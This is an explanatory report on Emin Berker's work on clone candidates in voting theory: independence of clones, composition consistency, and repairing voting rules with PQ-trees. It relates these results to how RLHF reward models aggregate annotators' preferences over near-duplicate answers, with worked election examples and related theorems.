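# Emin Berker's work on similar candidates in voting, and what it means for aggregating human preferences in AI alignment

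## Why near-identical options matter when human preferences are combined

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into a collective decision. Similar candidates in elections are one of its long-standing problems. When two candidates appeal to the same voters, they can split that support, and a third candidate can win even though most voters like that candidate less. Under some other voting rules, a candidate instead gains from having a near-copy on the ballot. Developers of AI language models face a similar problem because they train their models on people's comparisons of answers, and many of those answers are nearly identical.

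*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) begins with the 1934 Oregon governor's election. Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne, then ran as an independent. Zimmerman received 95,519 votes and Dunne 86,923, about 182,000 in total, but the Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677.

Ratip Emin Berker, the first author, is a PhD student in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, under Vincent Conitzer. He holds a Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* lists him in the first cohort. He began working on similar candidates as a student at Harvard, and he also studies games with imperfect recall, in which players may forget what they knew. This report draws on his papers for his views on AI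 alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values.

### From comparisons to a model's behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to make a language model's answers suit people. It has three steps.

In the first, annotators compare. Each sees a prompt with two answers the model has produced and picks the better one.

In the second, developers fit a reward model, a function that gives each answer a single score. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B depends only on d, A's score minus B's, and equals 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two means 88%. Developers adjust the scores until these predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

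The third step trains the language model itself (the "policy") to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours higher scores (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). With a large β, small differences in score lead to large differences in behaviour.

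The Bradley–Terry model treats every choice as a noisy reading of one shared scale. That is reasonable when annotators agree on what a good answer is and sometimes make mistakes. Suppose instead that 60 of 100 annotators always prefer a blunt answer and the other 40 always prefer a gentle one. Their combined comparisons look the same as those of 100 people who each choose the blunt answer 60% of the time. The fitted scores put the blunt answer ahead by the logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. If the starting model gave each answer half the time, training with β = 10 multiplies the odds of the blunt answer by 1.5 to the tenth power. The finished model then gives the blunt answer 98% of the time, although nobody decided that the 40 should count for so little.

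This is why Halpern and colleagues hold that, once annotators really disagree, fitting a reward model is no longer just estimation but preference aggregation, because one score per answer has to settle the conflict somehow. Berker takes the same view. In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) name AI alignment as a setting where people legitimately disagree and where assuming a single underlying truth may be "fundamentally flawed".

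### A programme for combining feedback

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that if training already aggregates preferences, developers might as well choose the method deliberately. The position paper grew out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. Much of it concerns four decisions that any developer who uses human feedback makes, knowingly or not.

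One question is what alternatives people are choosing between. These could in principle be whole neural networks, but nobody could compare those. In practice they are a handful of answers to one prompt. They could also be all possible answers, or probability distributions over answers, which would let a model vary its response to a controversial question.

Developers had mostly recruited the people who give feedback through labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Conitzer and colleagues would instead either select a group that represents everyone the system affects, drawing on the methods used for citizens' assemblies, or let those affected elect or appoint delegates.

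Feedback should be natural to give, informative about people's values and usable in training, but few forms meet all three criteria. Free-text comments were natural and informative, but the training methods of the time could not use them. Sorting answers alphabetically would be easy and usable, but it would reveal nothing about anyone's values.

The question of how to combine the feedback is the closest to classical voting theory. In one proposal, a jury of annotators ranks the same set of answers, a voting rule merges the rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. In another, a model learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer, and developers use it to simulate a representative population and combine the predicted ratings. The most radical proposal skips fine-tuning. For each prompt, a single model writes many candidate answers, and the system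 holds an election among them with simulated evaluators and returns the winner. All three proposals are designs presented without experiments.

In an example from the same paper, three voting rules elect three different candidates from the same 23 ballots. Four voters rank the candidates in the order ABC, 4 ACB, 9 BCA, 4 CAB and 2 CBA. The Borda count gives a candidate one point for each candidate a voter ranks below it, so here a first place earns two points and a second place one. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. The single transferable vote (STV) repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those votes to each voter's next choice. It removes C first and then elects A over B, by 12 votes to 11. Ranked Pairs, which accepts majority preferences from strongest to weakest and skips any that would create a cycle, elects B.

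No perfect rule exists that would let us avoid the choice. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship meets a short list of modest conditions on a collective ranking. Theorists usually relax the condition that the group's preference between A and B depends only on individuals' preferences between those two. Other options can then affect how the group ranks A against B, which is how near-copies can distort the result.

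Berker has also worked on how to choose a rule. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* describes a method that splits the evaluators at random into two groups, runs every admissible rule on both, and keeps the rule whose two results differ least. RLHF is one motivation for this work. Developers can consult only a limited set of annotators, and the finished model is less arbitrary if the rule would return much the same result for a different set. This consistency doesn't protect against near-copies, because both groups judge the same list of answers and can agree on the same distorted result. But users can restrict the admissible rules to those with other properties they want.

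By June 2026, when Halpern and colleagues published their survey, researchers had identified the voting rules that common training methods resemble and proved that those methods violate some basic requirements. They had also developed alternatives, including methods that don't give each answer a single score. Most of the results concern how to combine judgments, and the survey has little on who should give them. One result on the form of feedback is that if each annotator makes only one comparison, no method can distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is evenly split into strongly opposed camps. With two comparisons per annotator, this becomes possible under mild conditions.

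Halpern and colleagues also point out limits to the analogy with elections. An election scores only the candidates on the ballot, whereas a reward model must score answers that no annotator has seen, to untested prompts, on behalf of people who were not consulted. The trained model's behavior is also what ultimately matters, and a well-behaved reward model does not guarantee that the trained model will behave well.

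### Clones

Social choice theory offers many more requirements than any one application needs. For example, a safeguard against people voting twice under false names is vital online but unnecessary for a show of hands in a small meeting. Conitzer and colleagues want researchers to ask which requirements matter for AI, and they identify the treatment of near-identical options as one that does.

The paper gives the example of a group choosing a restaurant, where 52% prefer the Chinese restaurant and 48% the Indian one. Someone then points out that the Chinese restaurant has two floors and insists on listing them separately. The 52% split evenly over which floor to rank first, so the Indian restaurant wins with 48% under plurality, where the option with the most first places wins. The paper's criterion is that the extra listing should not affect whether one of the other options wins, or which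 of them does, though it may affect which floor the group ends up on. The paper doesn't recommend a particular rule. Near-identical options matter for AI because two chatbot answers to the same prompt are often very similar.

In 1987, the economist Nicolaus Tideman formally defined a clone set as a group of candidates such that no voter ranks an outsider between two of its members. Voters may still prefer one clone to another, and may disagree about which. The definition depends only on rankings, not on what the candidates are like. As Berker and colleagues acknowledge, two extremists from opposite ends of politics therefore form a clone set if every voter puts both at the bottom.

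Independence of clones is a requirement on voting rules. Take any clone set with at least two members and remove one of them from every ballot. The rule is independent of clones if

- the clone set has a winner among its members after the removal exactly when it had one before, and
- each candidate outside the set wins after the removal exactly when that candidate won before.

*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* tests this on an election with 12 voters and four candidates. Each column of the table is a ranking, with the best candidate at the top.

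| 4 voters | 3 voters | 3 voters | 2 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | c | a1 | a2 |
| c | a2 | a2 | a1 |
| a2 | a1 | b | b |
| a1 | b | c | c |

Candidates a1 and a2 are clones because they are next to each other in every column. Under plurality, b wins with 4 first places, against 3 for a1, 3 for c and 2 for a2. If a2 is removed, the two voters who ranked a2 first now rank a1 first, so a1 wins with 5 first places to b's 4. Plurality breaks both conditions because removing a losing clone makes b lose and a member of the clone set win.

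STV elects a1 whether or not a2 runs. With all four running, a2 goes out first and its two votes pass to a1, who then has 5. Next c goes out with 3. Those three voters ranked a2 second, but a2 is already out, so their votes also go to a1, who beats b by 8 to 4. If a2 doesn't run, the count starts at the second round. Tideman showed that STV is independent of clones in every election.

The Borda count fails on the same ballots in the other direction, because adding a second clone helps the clone set. Without a2, a1 and b tie on 13 points. With all four candidates, a2 wins outright with 22 points, against 17 each for b and c and 16 for a1. For this reason, Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2022), in the earlier Harvard paper *Obvious Independence of Clones*, describe plurality as "clone-negative" and Borda as "clone-positive".

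In the restaurant example, the Borda effect can be strong enough to overturn a majority. This happens if the Indian restaurant's two floors are listed separately, the Chinese restaurant remains one option, and everyone prefers the upper floor to the lower. Among 100 voters, the Chinese restaurant gets two points from each of its 52 supporters, for a total of 104. The Indian upper floor gets two points from each of its own 48 supporters and one from each of the other 52, for a total of 148. The minority's choice wins because listing the lower floor gives the upper floor an extra point from every voter, but gives the Chinese restaurant an extra point only from its own supporters. This is the more worrying direction for AI, since standard reward fitting behaves much like a Borda count.

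### Why model answers come in near-copies

Berker and colleagues say that clone sets are unlikely in most political elections, because a single voter who ranks another candidate between the clones breaks the set. They expect clones where the candidates are not people. For example, someone can add a lightly edited draft to a vote on an organisation's principles. A developer can also fine-tune a model slightly and enter the new version on a public leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes.

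In RLHF, near-identical options arise without any such manoeuvre. Developers draw candidate answers from a language model, which, as Halpern and colleagues explain, tends to concentrate on a few kinds of answer to any given prompt. The same substantive answer then appears in many versions, reworded, reordered, or padded out. The number of versions depends as much on sampling and filtering as on anyone's preferences. Developers can merge exact duplicates before training, but paraphrases are harder to handle because someone has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as the same.

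Berker and colleagues argue briefly that their work is relevant because a small tweak to an answer, or to a whole model, is unlikely to lift it past significantly better rivals. The original and the tweaked version will therefore sit next to each other in people's rankings and form a clone set. The researchers want training methods that are independent of clones, and ideally methods that meet the stronger requirement of composition consistency, which also governs which clone wins. Their reasoning is plausible when the rivals are far apart in quality. When they are close, some annotators will rank an unrelated answer between two paraphrases, and a single such ranking means that the pair no longer counts as clones and the guarantee no longer applies.

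## Theorems about voting rules: from independence of clones to composition consistency

Independence of clones governs whether a member of a clone set wins, but not which one. In a vote over chatbot answers, the winning set might be five phrasings of the same advice, four clear and one garbled. A rule that satisfies independence of clones can still choose the garbled one, even if most annotators rank it below the other four.

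Composition consistency is a stronger requirement that covers this choice too. Gilbert Laffond, Jean Lainé and Jean-François Laslier introduced it in 1996, apparently without knowing of Tideman's work, and for decades researchers mostly studied the two properties separately. In their 2025 paper, Berker and colleagues put both in one framework and work out which voting rules satisfy each.

The definition compares a rule with a two-step version of itself:

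1. Divide the candidates into clone sets, counting a candidate without clones as a set of one. Treat each set as a single candidate on every ballot, which is possible because its members are always next to each other, and run the rule on these shorter ballots.
2. For each set that wins, delete everyone else from the original ballots and run the same rule on the members.

A rule is composition-consistent if its two-step version gives the same winners as the rule itself for every election and every way of dividing the candidates into clone sets.

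STV fails this test on the 12-voter election described earlier. On the shorter ballots, where the clone set A replaces a1 and a2, 5 voters rank the candidates A, b, c, 4 rank them b, c, A, and 3 rank them c, A, b. STV elects A, just as it elected a1 when a2 did not run. Within A, voters prefer a2 to a1 by 9 to 3, so the two-step version elects a2. But STV elects a1 when run on the full ballots. Only two voters rank a2 first, so a2 is eliminated in the first round, and STV never uses the preference for a2 over a1 on the seven ballots headed by b or c.

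Every composition-consistent rule is also independent of clones. The shorter ballots are the same whether a clone set has two members or ten, so deleting a clone can't change which sets win. Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig stated this in 2016 for rules that output lotteries, and Berker and colleagues prove it for rules that output winners.

They also clear up a confusion about the definition of clones. Some authors, including Conitzer and colleagues in their position paper on alignment, had described Laffond's definition as looser than Tideman's. The two definitions are identical when applied to ballots. Laffond and his co-authors also gave a looser definition that uses only majority results. It groups two candidates if they beat and lose to the same rivals, even when individual voters rank other candidates between them.

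### Which rules pass

Most well-known rules that are independent of clones are not composition-consistent. The 12-voter election is also a counterexample for Alternative-Smith. This rule first removes every candidate outside the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat every outsider head to head. It then removes the candidate with the fewest first places, and repeats both steps until one candidate remains. In the example, majorities prefer A to b, b to c and c to A, so the Smith set initially contains every candidate. The rule then eliminates a2, as STV does, and eventually elects a1.

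The Schulze method and Split Cycle fail on a different election, with 15 voters, in which p and q are clones.

| 6 voters | 5 voters | 2 voters | 2 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | y | x | x |
| q | q | y | y |
| x | p | p | q |
| y | x | q | p |

The clones p and q both beat x by 11 to 4, x beats y by 10 to 5, and y beats both clones by 9 to 6. Voters prefer p to q by 8 to 7, so a composition-consistent rule that elects this clone set and follows the majority when there are only two candidates must elect p alone.

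The Schulze method compares chains of majority wins and measures each chain by its smallest margin. The direct win of p over q has a margin of only 1. The chain from p to x to y to q and the chain from q to x to y to p both have a smallest margin of 3, so p and q tie. Split Cycle discards the narrowest win in every cycle, which in the cycle p, q, x, y is p's win over q. Both rules therefore return p and q as joint winners, and the only comparison that separates them has no effect on the result.

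Ranked Pairs does better on the 12-voter election. It accepts b over c and a2 over a1 (both 9 to 3), then both clones over b (8 to 4). It skips c's wins over the clones (7 to 5) because they would create cycles, so a2 wins.

Ranked Pairs needs a way to handle majorities that are equally strong. Tideman's original version returns every candidate who wins under some ordering of the tied majorities. Zavist and Tideman showed in 1989 that this version isn't even independent of clones, and they proposed breaking ties with one fixed voter's ballot. Berker and colleagues prove that the resulting rule is composition-consistent. Their proof starts from a known property of the ranking that Ranked Pairs produces. If x is above y, a chain of majorities leads down the ranking from x to y, and each of them takes priority over any majority for y against x. They show that this property still holds when each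 clone set is replaced by a single candidate, and when all candidates outside a clone set are removed.

Letting one voter break ties gives that voter more power than the rest. An obvious fix is to let every voter in turn break the ties and declare all the resulting candidates joint winners. This treats voters equally and keeps independence of clones, but it loses composition consistency. Suppose there are two voters, one ranking the candidates abc and the other cba. The modified rule returns a and c. But a and b are clones, the set they form ties with c, and a and b tie with each other, so applying the rule first to the clone set and c, and then within the clone set, returns all three.

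Choosing the tie-breaking voter at random doesn't help either. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) discusses the version of the property for rules that output lotteries, which requires a clone's probability to equal its set's probability times its own probability within the set. In the two-voter example, c should get one half and a and b one quarter each, but the random tie-breaker gives a and c one half each and b nothing.

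One version of the Uncovered Set, due to Donald Gillies, also passes. It removes a candidate if some rival beats that candidate and loses only to candidates who beat them both. In the 12-voter election, it removes a1 and leaves a2, b and c as joint winners. Joint winners are typical, because the rule picks a single winner only when one candidate beats every other head to head. A slightly different version, based on work by Peter Fishburn, gives the same results whenever there are no majority ties, but it isn't even independent of clones.

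| Rule | Independent of clones | Composition-consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | no | no |
| STV | yes | no |
| Alternative-Smith | yes | no |
| Schulze | yes | no |
| Split Cycle | yes | no |
| Smith set | yes | no |
| Ranked Pairs, all orders of tied majorities | no | no |
| Ranked Pairs, one fixed voter breaks ties | yes | yes |
| Ranked Pairs, union over tie-breaking voters | yes | no |
| Uncovered Set (Gillies) | yes | yes |
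| Uncovered Set (Fishburn) | no | no |

### Repairing a rule with a tree of clone sets

Neither of the rules that pass is very attractive, since one favours a particular voter and the other often leaves the winner undecided. The paper's main constructive result is a way to make any neutral rule (one that doesn't depend on the candidates' names) composition-consistent.

The natural idea is to run the two-step version and stop there, but an election can have many clone sets, some inside others and some overlapping. If one voter ranks abcd and another dcab, then {a, b}, {c, d} and {a, b, c} are all clone sets. The repair uses a PQ-tree, a data structure that Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko had applied to clone sets in 2012. Its leaves are the candidates, and each internal node is a clone set whose branches are smaller clone sets or single candidates. There are two kinds of node:

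- At a P-node, no group of branches forms a clone set, apart from all of them together.
- At a Q-node, every voter ranks the branches either in one fixed order or in exactly the reverse order. Any run of neighbouring branches is then a clone set, which is how overlaps arise.

The repaired rule starts at the root and works down. At a P-node, it runs the original rule with the branches as candidates and continues into the winning branch. At a Q-node, it only needs to compare the first two branches, because the voters split the same way between the earlier and later branch in every pair. If the first branch wins, the rule continues into it, and if the second wins, the rule continues into the last branch. If there is a tie, it follows all the tied branches, which at a Q-node means every branch.

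For the 12-voter election, the root is a P-node with branches b, c and the clone set A. STV elects A at the root, as before. It then runs again inside A and elects a2 by 9 to 3.

Berker and colleagues prove that the repaired rule is always composition-consistent. It gives the same result as the original in any election without clones, and a rule that was already composition-consistent doesn't change. If the original treats voters equally, always picks a single winner, or always elects any candidate who beats every other head to head, so does the repaired version.

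A rule can lose monotonicity, under which moving a winner up on some ballots never makes that candidate lose, and participation, under which nobody gets a worse result by voting. Berker and colleagues give an example with plurality and 11 voters, restated here with different letters.

| 2 voters | 4 voters | 2 voters | 3 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | t | s | u |
| s | r | t | r |
| t | s | r | s |
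| u | u | u | t |

The clone set {r, s, t} beats u by 8 to 3, and within it r wins with 5 first places to 4 for t and 2 for s. Suppose one of the three voters on the right moves r to the top and votes r, u, s, t. This ballot puts u between r and s, so {r, s, t} is no longer a clone set. Plain plurality then applies to all four candidates, and t wins with 4 first places to 3 for r, so moving r up on one ballot has made r lose. If a twelfth voter casts the same ballot instead, t also wins, even though this voter ranks t last and r would have won without their vote.

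Berker and colleagues respond with weaker, "clone-aware" versions of these properties, which consider only changes that leave the clone sets intact. The repair preserves these weaker versions. They justify the restriction by assuming that clone sets reflect candidates' actual positions in some shared space, so realistic changes to the ballots won't break up the sets. This is a strong assumption to make about annotators, who make mistakes and disagree about close cases. One careless ranking can break up a clone set, which stops the repair from working on that set and can change the winner.

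The repair can be computed efficiently. With n voters and m candidates, building the tree takes O(nm³) time. The original rule then runs at most m times, each time on no more candidates than the largest number of branches at a P-node (or two, if there are no P-nodes). If the original rule runs in polynomial time, so does the repaired one. The tree can also make slow rules practical. For example, finding all the winners of Tideman's original Ranked Pairs is NP-hard when there are many candidates, but it becomes manageable if most of them are clones and the tree has few branches at each node.

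This efficiency matters most when candidates are easy to copy and there are many of them. Besides AI outputs, Berker and colleagues mention choosing among AI models with benchmarks as the voters, since variants of one model tend to score alike on each benchmark. They also mention combining results from several search engines, each of which is likely to list copies of a web page together.

### Rules that output a ranking

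The rules so far have only picked winners, but a reward model scores every answer and so ranks them all. Berker and colleagues extend composition consistency to rules that output a ranking, or several if there is a tie. Each clone set must appear as an unbroken block in every output ranking. The blocks must follow the order in which the rule ranks the clone sets, and the candidates within a block must follow the order in which the rule ranks them when no other candidates are running.

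No rule of this kind can both treat voters equally and be composition-consistent. Berker and colleagues prove this using only two voters, one who ranks abc and one who ranks cba.

One voter ranks the clone set {a, b} above c and the other ranks it below. A rule that treats voters and candidates equally must therefore return both orders, and likewise both orders of a and b. Composition consistency then fixes the output as abc, bac, cab and cba. But {b, c} is also a clone set, and the same argument gives abc, acb, bca and cba. The two lists differ, so no such rule can be composition consistent for both clone sets.

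The argument depends on an exact tie between voters with opposite rankings. This can't happen with an odd number of voters, because one of the two opposite orders has a majority at every Q-node. Berker and colleagues observe that a rule could then avoid the impossibility by outputting the majority order at each Q-node. They leave the details, including which other properties the rule would keep, to future work. The impossibility is a small obstacle for a panel of annotators who each rank the same answers, since a developer can choose an odd number of them. It is more serious where ties are common and nobody controls who votes.

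A ranking rule can also be composition-consistent if it gives up equal treatment. Ranked Pairs with one fixed tie-breaking voter is an example, and the paper constructs another by nesting versions of STV inside one another.

### Candidates' incentives to run

Clones also affect who stands for election. The paper models this as a game in which each candidate chooses whether to run and wants the winner to be as close to themselves as possible. The distance between two candidates is the size of the smallest clone set containing both, minus one. In the 12-voter election, a1 and a2 are at distance 1, and each is at distance 3 from b and from c. Under plurality, a2 does better by dropping out, because the winner then changes from b to a1.

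If the rule is independent of clones, running is a dominant strategy, meaning that a candidate never gets a worse result by running, whatever the others do. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton proved a contrasting theorem in 2001. They allowed candidates any preferences over each other, as long as each liked themselves best. They found that dictatorship is the only rule that always elects a candidate whom all voters rank first, if there is one, and never gives any candidate a reason to withdraw. Berker and colleagues avoid that conclusion by tying candidates' preferences to the clone sets.

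A candidate may still not see that running is safe. Berker and colleagues borrow a stricter standard from the economist Shengwu Li, under which a choice is obviously dominant if its worst outcome is at least as good as the best outcome of any alternative. Running under STV does not meet this standard when all candidates decide at once. If a1 runs and b drops out, c can win, whereas if a1 drops out, a2 might win. A cautious a1 could therefore withdraw for fear that c will win, even though running never does harm.

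With a composition-consistent rule, the organiser can work down the tree and wait to ask each candidate whether they are running until reaching the smallest clone set that contains them. By the time a1 has to decide, A has already beaten b and c. If a1 drops out, a2 wins, and if a1 runs, either a1 or a2 wins, so running is obviously safe. If the clone sets are parties, voters could rank the parties first and the winning party could then hold its primary, with the same result as if all its candidates had been on the ballot.

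This could matter for public leaderboards, where developers choose which models to submit and may not trust the organiser. Under this procedure, the organiser can promise each developer that if they enter their model when asked, the winner will come from that model's smallest clone set. The developer can then check the promise against the result. None of this applies to RLHF datasets, because the answers in them are not agents who choose whether to enter.

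The idea of obviousness goes back to Berker and colleagues' 2022 Harvard preprint, which introduced "obvious independence of clones". According to a footnote in the 2025 paper, this definition was identical to composition consistency, though Berker and colleagues hadn't noticed the connection. The two papers have the same aim, but the definition in the October 2022 preprint is different. It covers rules that can be run as a series of eliminations, where removing clones doesn't change the order in which the non-clones are eliminated. Berker and colleagues prove there that STV meets this definition, and STV is not composition-consistent.

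### The case for alignment

Berker's own argument for applying these results to AI is one paragraph at the end of the 2025 paper. Berker and colleagues point out that model outputs are easy to copy and tweak, and they rely on a result by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell that standard RLHF implicitly uses the Borda count. In the restaurant example, Borda let the minority's choice win once someone listed the Indian restaurant's two floors separately.

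Later papers, including *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), repeat the link to Borda, but the link depends on how developers collect the comparisons. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that if a single evaluator labels each comparison, RLHF respects pairwise majorities and ranks first any answer that beats all others head to head. Under that assumption, the extra listing would not change the winner, because the Chinese restaurant still beats each Indian floor by 52 to 48.

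Berker and colleagues also point to work by Xu and colleagues on the bad behaviour that clone-sensitive training can produce, and to a modified form of RLHF by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that is more robust to clones. They describe developing RLHF methods that implicitly use composition-consistent rules as a natural next goal, but they don't propose such a method. Their tree needs complete rankings of a fixed list of answers, but RLHF usually has scattered comparisons of pairs, and clone sets can't be identified directly from these.

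Berker and colleagues note that opposite extremists can form a clone set. This also limits their results on incentives, because the model then wrongly treats the two as allies. In RLHF, a rude answer and an empty one would count as clones if every annotator put both at the bottom. For such cases they suggest other measures of similarity, such as how close two candidates are on a left–right scale, but leave open whether their theorems would hold under these measures.

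## Theorems about training methods: can reward learning be made robust to clones?

Berker and colleagues rely on a link between standard RLHF and the Borda count. This link follows in a few lines from the way developers fit a reward model.

### Why scores follow average win rates

Take one prompt and a fixed list of answers. Write P(x ≻ y) for the share of annotators who prefer x to y, and r(x) for the score of x. Halpern and colleagues start with an idealised case in which the developer knows these shares exactly and can give each answer any score, whatever the others get. Bradley–Terry fitting then chooses the scores that minimise the loss

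L(r) = − Σ P(x ≻ y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) is the predicted chance of winning with a lead of d. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For every answer x, this gives

average over y of P(x ≻ y) = average over y of σ(r(x) − r(y)).

The left side is the average win rate of x, which is how often annotators prefer it to an answer drawn at random from the list, counting a comparison with itself as one half. The right side is the win rate the model predicts. It is the same increasing function of r(x) for every answer, so an answer with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. The Borda count gives the same ranking. Ernst Zermelo gave this identity in a 1929 paper on tournament results. Developers often penalize large scores so that a minimum always exists. This adds a term that also increases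 with r(x), so the ranking stays the same.

An answer's average win rate depends on which other answers are in the list. Suppose 5 annotators rank three answers in the order abc, 4 rank them bca and 3 rank them cab. We then add a copy of one answer, and annotators like the copy exactly as much as the original.

| Answer | Average win rate | With a copy of c | With a copy of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 19/36 | 24/48 | 27/48 |
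| b | 19/36 | 28/48 | 25/48 |
| c | 16/36 | 22/48 | 19/48 |

Answers a and b tie at first, but adding a second copy of an answer can break the tie without anyone changing their preferences. A second c puts b ahead, because b beats c by 9 to 3 while a loses to c by 7 to 5. Adding a second b instead puts a ahead, because a beats b by 8 to 4.

Many developers reduce each comparison to a majority label before fitting a reward model. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat head to head. This protects an answer that beats every other one, but here each of the three answers beats only one rival, and adding a copy of c gives b a second win.

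### Robustness to approximate clones

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, state the problem as a formal requirement. They treat each answer as a point in a space. The point could be the answer's text embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. They assume that each annotator values nearby answers similarly. If two answers are a distance d apart, no annotator's values for them differ by more than a constant K times d.

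A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for any list of answers and any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one

- changes the score of every existing answer by at most δ, and
- gives the new answer and its neighbour scores that differ by at most δ.

The definition applies to representative datasets, in which the recorded win shares match the population's. It is stricter than independence of clones because it protects every score, not only who wins.

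Standard fitting with a penalty on large scores ("regularised maximum likelihood") fails this test. The proof uses annotators who choose with some randomness, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Of them, 40% favour a, then b, then c; 30% favour c, then a, then b; and 30% favour b, then c, then a. The win shares add up to 1.59 for a, 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c. Adding an exact copy of c puts b ahead of a, by 2.14 to 2.04. Because a and b swap places, at least one of their scores must change by some fixed amount, whatever ε is chosen, even though the copy is at distance zero.

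Procaccia and colleagues repair the method by weighting each answer by the share of the answer space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the list. They multiply each pair's term in the loss by the weights of both answers, and they weight the penalty as well. The resulting scores rank answers by a weighted average win rate, in which a win over an answer counts for less if other answers lie close to it.

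Their example places answers at three corners of a unit square. The answers at (0,0) and (1,1) each have weight 0.375, and the one at (1,0) has weight 0.25. The example then adds a near-copy of (1,1) at (0.9,1).

| Answer | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1,0) | 0.25 | 0.240 |
| (1,1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9,1) | – | 0.395 |

The near-copy takes most of its neighbour's weight and only a little from the others. The pair's combined weight rises from 0.375 to 0.420, but the increase shrinks to zero as the copy moves closer to the original. Someone trying to promote an answer could therefore still gain a little by adding variants that are some distance apart.

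In the illustration with 12 annotators, suppose a, b and c start with a weight of one third each. If c and its copy split c's third equally, a and b tie again, each with a weighted win rate of 19/36. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones in general, provided that annotators' values change gradually.

### What the guarantee depends on

The weights depend on a choice of embedding, a measure of distance and a boundary for the answer space. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the designer now has to specify when two answers count as close, instead of finding duplicates. The weighted method approximates what standard fitting would do if every possible answer were in the list, using the nearest collected answer to stand in for each missing one. If the boundary takes in a large region with only one odd answer in it, that answer therefore gets a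 large weight, even if a language model would never write anything in that region.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, give general conditions for weights that resist duplication: symmetry, continuity and a requirement that similar items share weight. They also give a method for constructing such weights in Euclidean spaces. The designer therefore has other weights to choose from, but still has to choose a distance.

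The theorem also assumes enough comparisons between every pair of answers to reveal the true win shares. But a language model often generates new answers for each comparison, so an answer may appear only once. Procaccia and colleagues suggest first grouping similar answers and treating each group as one alternative, as they do in a small experiment with descriptions of Paris. Someone then has to decide how similar answers must be to share a group, a decision the weights were meant to make less important.

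Even with unlimited data, stable scores can be far from the average value annotators place on the answers. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the mean reward of a mixed population, even with two types of annotator and two answers, a and b. In one population, everyone values b above a by 0.69, so a wins a third of the comparisons. In another, half the annotators value b above a by 6.91 and the other half value a above b by 0.69. Again a wins a third of the comparisons, but b's mean lead is now 3.11. The data are identical, so any algorithm must return the same scores for both populations, and more extreme values can make the difference between their mean leads arbitrarily large. Robustness to clones therefore guarantees that scores are consistent between datasets, but doesn't ensure that they are right.

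### Two ideas of a clone

"Clone" means different things in the two literatures. Voters may strongly prefer one of Tideman's clones to another, but in Procaccia and colleagues' work, exact clones are answers at the same point in the space, so every annotator values them equally.

Two answers can meet either definition without meeting the other. A rude answer and an empty one may be clones on the ballots but far apart in an embedding. Two paraphrases may be almost at the same point in the embedding even though one annotator's ranking keeps them from being clones on the ballots.

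Composition consistency is worth having when copies differ in quality. If annotators value two copies equally, it doesn't matter which one the model prefers, and independence of clones is enough. But two medical answers, for example, might differ by a single digit in a dose, and an embedding could place them close together although annotators value them very differently. The constant K would then have to be very large, and the guarantee would cover only answers much closer together than these two. We want the method to distinguish between such answers.

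### When the reward model gets a unanimous preference wrong

So far, each answer could have any score. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, which lets it score answers that no annotator has seen. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this restriction can make the model violate even unanimous preferences.

They study linear reward models, which score each answer by a weighted sum of a few numerical features. In their counterexample, a, b and c have the features (2,1), (1,1) and (0,0), and a′, b′ and c′ are their near-copies. A majority of annotators rank the answers a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, and the rest rank them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. All annotators therefore prefer c′ to c.

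With the Bradley–Terry loss, the best scores for a, b and c on their own are evenly spaced, like their values on the first feature (2, 1 and 0). The fitted model therefore puts all its weight on that feature. Each near-copy has slightly less of the first feature than its original, and c′ has slightly more of the second feature. If the copies are close enough, adding them barely changes the fit, so the model scores c′ below c. This error adds almost nothing to the loss because the two answers are so close together, and correcting it would worsen the fit on the larger disagreements.

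Since c and c′ are next to each other in every ranking, they form a clone set, and the model gives the higher score to the one that everyone ranks lower. Composition consistency rules out this kind of mistake. The mistake can't happen when scores are unrestricted, because c′ has the higher average win rate. Procaccia and colleagues' guarantee also assumes unrestricted scores, so it doesn't automatically apply to a reward model with shared parameters.

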